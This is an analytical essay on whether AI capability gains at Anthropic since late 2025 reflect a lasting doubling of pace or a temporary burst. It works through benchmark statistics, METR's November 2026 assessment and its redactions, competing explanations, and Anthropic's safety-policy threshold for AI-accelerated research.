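Suppose a capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for the ECI frontier since September 2024, and then progress seems to speed up. There may have been a one-off jump of 6 points, perhaps from an unusually large training run, or the yearly rate may have doubled to 28 points. The table shows the points gained since the change.

| Months since the change | Old trend | One-off jump | Doubled rate | Doubled rate minus jump |
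|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 7 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 11.8 | 11.7 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 16.5 | 21 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 8 |

A sudden jump and a doubled rate predict almost the same score after five months, and their predictions differ by 8 points after twelve. They also differ widely at the very start, but that helps only an observer who already knows when the change began. Someone who sees a single model 6 points above the old line can't tell whether a jump has just happened or the rate doubled five months earlier.

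Measurement error makes it take longer to tell a lasting acceleration from a burst. Suppose one new model comes out and its score has a 90% margin of error of three points either way, as Claude Fable 5's did. An observer who chooses whichever explanation predicted the closer score would be wrong 39% of the time at six months, 11% at nine months and about 1% at twelve. If the margin were about 1.6 points, as Epoch AI's is for o3, the error rate would already be 1% at nine months.

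The timing of releases also matters. A developer that releases a model every six months gives a nearly useless reading at month six and a good one at month twelve. If four models came out around month nine and their errors were independent, averaging them would halve the margin of error and cut the error rate from 11% to below 1%. Four models at month five would not help distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same score at that point.

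Frequent releases can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't, if the analyst counts only record scores. Suppose six equally capable models come out in the same month, each with a three-point margin of error. The highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, just by luck. With twelve models, it will be about 3 points too high. A test that uses all of a developer's main models avoids this bias.

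The old rate is uncertain too, especially if it is estimated from only a few models. An error of 2 points a year in that rate is a quarter of the 8-point difference at month twelve. Epoch AI's WeirdML test had a similar weakness.

A burst takes longer to recognise because its scores match those of a permanent doubling until it ends. If the rate then returns to 14 points a year, the scores differ by 3.5 points after three months and 7 points after six.

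### The Mythos jump

This problem arose in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The company calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models. Anthropic's best scores had risen by 13.6 AECI points a year across eight models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. In the worked example, a jump and a doubled rate look the same at almost exactly this point.

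Todd considered four explanations at the time. The high score might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the ECI. The company might have made an unusually large increase in training computation. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. AI might have begun learning general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting its own errors. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress was three times as fast. Todd found the fluke and the large training run most plausible, partly because researchers' estimated productivity gains were too small to triple the pace of progress.

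Each explanation implies something different about the models that followed.

| Explanation | Expected pattern in later models |
|---|---|
| Fluke or catching up | Scores return to Anthropic's old line or to the pace of other developers |
| Unusually large training run | The largest models stay about 6 points above the old line but rise no faster |
| General skills for long tasks | Scores speed up on long tasks and less on other tests |
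| Much faster research | Models of every size improve faster |

Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was the first check. It was only 1.0 point above the old line, well within the noise. This favoured the large training run as the explanation, because much faster research should have helped the smaller Opus models too. But Anthropic had little time to apply any new methods to Opus 4.7, so the result was weak evidence against a speed-up that had only just begun.

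Todd also listed five indicators to watch over the next three months.

| Indicator | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's METR time horizon at 80% reliability | METR's tests were running out of sufficiently hard tasks |
| Whether the next big releases were above trend on the ECI | Claude Fable 5 was within a point of Epoch AI's trend line |
| Whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing faster than OpenAI's | Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers on Ramp's platform |
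| Better estimates of AI uplift | METR's pilot found a 1.8-fold speed-up between two models on one task |
| Whether computing prices kept rising | By July, renting an H100 cost 50% more than in December |

The time horizon was the hardest measure to use. Todd expected a horizon of about six hours at 80% reliability and about 40 hours at 50%, but METR's longest task took people only 30 hours.

The ECI result counts against an acceleration across the whole industry, but not necessarily against one inside Anthropic. Early ECI estimates put Mythos Preview on trend, but a reader of Todd's article pointed out that they were only Anthropic's own AECI figures converted to the ECI scale, so they weren't an independent check.

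Revenue is weaker evidence of a lasting acceleration than it appears. Todd calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Combined growth can accelerate even if no company's own growth rate rises. Suppose OpenAI starts with $9 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, only because Anthropic's share of the total increases.

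Computing prices would rise if AI became much more capable, but also if many more customers used AI of the same quality. None of the five indicators showed a lasting acceleration. Only the uplift pilot directly addressed whether AI was speeding up research, and METR didn't publish it until the end of November.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Much stronger evidence came from inside Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks there and published its assessment of the company on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. It accepted no payment, but Anthropic provided free tokens for the work.

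Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use them, so METR could place these models on the same timeline as public ones. But METR did not test the unreleased models itself. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to them, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

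METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR said a pace near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have been surprising. The estimates it could publish come from AECI scores.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
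|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, such as how difficulty varies among tasks. Different assumptions about difficulty stretch or compress parts of the scale, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 therefore better reflects what the benchmark scores alone can establish.

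METR offers two interpretations of the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison misleading. Only the first interpretation would weaken the case for a doubling, and the published scores don't show which is correct.

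The unreleased models matter most for ruling out a simple jump. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This matches the worked example, in which a full year of data distinguishes a jump from a doubled rate. But Anthropic improved relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, which could make the later change look larger than it was.

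METR's estimate of the cause is less certain than its estimate of the pace. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't responsible. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Tadepalli also argues that METR's figure credits AI with gains that came from extra computation for experiments.

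*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the findings outsiders would most like to check, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, along with important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR says these redactions covered most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

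Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's reason is credible, because a method that doubles the pace at one company would be valuable to its rivals. But the redactions leave the public with only an expert judgement and a set of benchmark scores.

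METR disclosed several weaknesses in the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund METR and that it takes no compensation for its evaluations, so it has no direct financial reason to please Anthropic.

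### Did reasoning methods reach Anthropic late?

The acceleration could also be explained without any contribution from AI. In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the ECI record by company and finds that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models and pulled ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's models show no break that year. Their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible even in the public scores.

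Each company therefore seems to have sped up once, by about the same factor, with steady progress before and after. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning methods, we might expect the frontier to rise at four times its original rate, but it doesn't. nostalgebraist asks why the break at Anthropic couldn't be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

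The ECI frontier rose at almost the same rate before and after GPT-5's release, which supports this account. A company that catches up can double its own pace without changing the frontier's. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quoted also favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted the cause.

Timing is a problem for the argument. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could use extended reasoning, in February 2025, about eight months before the break that METR identified. The argument could still hold if the large gains came only when Anthropic greatly increased its reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't tell when that happened.

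The explanation is partly consistent with METR's view that non-AI factors played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about why the faster pace continued through 2026. METR saw separate internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computation used for each, which should have helped it recognise a late expansion of reinforcement learning. Its judgement that AI became the main cause therefore deserves some weight, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

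Both explanations could be partly right. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph in several ways. One version leaves out the mid-sized Sonnet models and shows a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. Another starts the steeper slope ten weeks later, to allow for the time researchers need to make use of a new model, and gives a factor of 1.69. Both versions fit the scores quite well. If either is correct, treating the whole rise as a change of slope would overstate the lasting acceleration.

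In dprkay's fit, the Opus models have recently risen by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. At those rates, a five-point Mythos lead would disappear in about nine months, so either the Opus line will flatten or the Mythos line will steepen. dprkay suggests that Anthropic has been training Opus models on the output of Mythos models, which would make the faster Opus rise a temporary period of catching up. Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos line.

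With so few models and such wide margins of error, anyone who tries enough versions of the graph will find several that look convincing. dprkay acknowledges that the apparent pattern could be noise. The exercise still shows that the published scores aren't enough to distinguish a pure change of slope from a jump followed by a smaller change of slope.

If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, a burst is also more likely. If it already takes up most of Anthropic's training computation, as dprkay suspects, that share can't double again. The resulting slowdown would be the one forecast in *METR Time Horizons*, delayed by a year at Anthropic.

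### Another possible burst at OpenAI

The late-arrival explanation implies that OpenAI, which sped up in 2024, should not speed up again for the same reason. The steep fall in its pretraining loss since February 2026 therefore needs another cause. Reinforcement learning can't be that cause, because it comes after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives this as a basic property of loss.

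gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing power that it had been unable to use before. Loss would then fall quickly for a while and slow down when the backlog ran out.

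The size of the fall is roughly what a backlog would produce. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.117. At the old rate, two delayed years plus nine normal months would account for only half of that, but the old rate includes the two bad years. If OpenAI made no progress in two of the four years from 2022 to 2025, it lowered the loss by an average of 0.044 a year in the other two. At that rate, the backlog and nine months of normal progress come to 0.121, close to the actual fall. OpenAI probably made some progress during the two bad years, though, which would leave part of the fall unexplained.

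AI-assisted research could also have contributed. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI. If AI is the main cause, loss should keep falling quickly after the backlog is gone, and other companies should see a similar change. Anthropic published a loss curve in December 2026, so companies can now be compared. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as wanting such comparisons as a basis for shared safety standards.

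### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between a lasting acceleration and a burst matters in practice for Anthropic, whose safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold when two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automation is responsible, rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs.

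Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that their catastrophic risks were low.

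Anthropic said in August that the speed-up was not yet twofold. But Brinsa reports that the private version of its report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the figures in it. The 0.03 difference between that and two is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so it can't show whether Anthropic's speed-up had reached twofold.

The result also depends on the old rate. dprkay puts the new slope on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15 if the speed-up is 1.9-fold. Compared with Anthropic's own earlier trend of 13.6, the same slope would be a 2.1-fold speed-up, assuming the scale hasn't changed. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, not the average, so if Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year, the threshold would be 36 and 29 would fall short.

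Cotra's reading is still reasonable, because the policy's threshold depends only on what Anthropic observes or expects and on what is plausible. METR's central estimate and its guess about AI's role come close to meeting both conditions. Crossing a threshold with such a low standard of proof can justify precautions, but it doesn't show that the faster pace will last.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

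Some kinds of evidence would distinguish these explanations much better than others. The list starts with the most informative.

1. Monthly figures for the inputs to Anthropic's models, checked by outsiders, would help most. They would need to cover computation for pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments, together with the gains from better methods. A sharp rise in reinforcement learning in late 2025 would support the late-arrival explanation, while growing gains from methods without a matching rise in computation or staff would point to AI. METR has already seen much of this evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how it allocates computation and how much research AI performs, and to admit evaluators from several organisations, but efficiency gains are not among its three measures.

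2. A second acceleration at other companies would be hard to explain by late arrival. OpenAI has used reasoning methods since 2024, so a lasting rise in its ECI slope during 2027 would favour AI-assisted research. If Anthropic alone stays on a steeper line, catching up becomes more likely.

3. Another year of AECI scores, with internal models and their dates included, would show whether the faster pace continues. At 28 points a year, a return to 14 would leave scores 14 points lower after twelve months. Compounding acceleration is harder to detect. If the yearly rate grew smoothly from 28 to 42, scores would be only about 6.5 points higher after a year than with a constant rate of 28. Anthropic would have to keep the index's tasks and weights fixed, or publish both versions when it changes them.

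4. Larger randomised trials could measure how much newer models speed up research. Unlike METR's pilot, they should include open-ended projects and run long enough to reach a usable finding. They would test whether AI is a strong enough cause, but not whether ideas are getting harder to find at the same time.

5. Success rates on employees' real tasks, sorted by length, would show whether higher scores bring more useful work. Naam has asked Anthropic to match the data that OpenAI publishes. A flat trend on real tasks would suggest that much of the acceleration is specific to benchmarks, but a rising one would fit several causes.

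6. Revenue, chip prices and the number of new releases would help least. All of them could rise during a burst, a lasting acceleration or a period of steady progress with growing demand.
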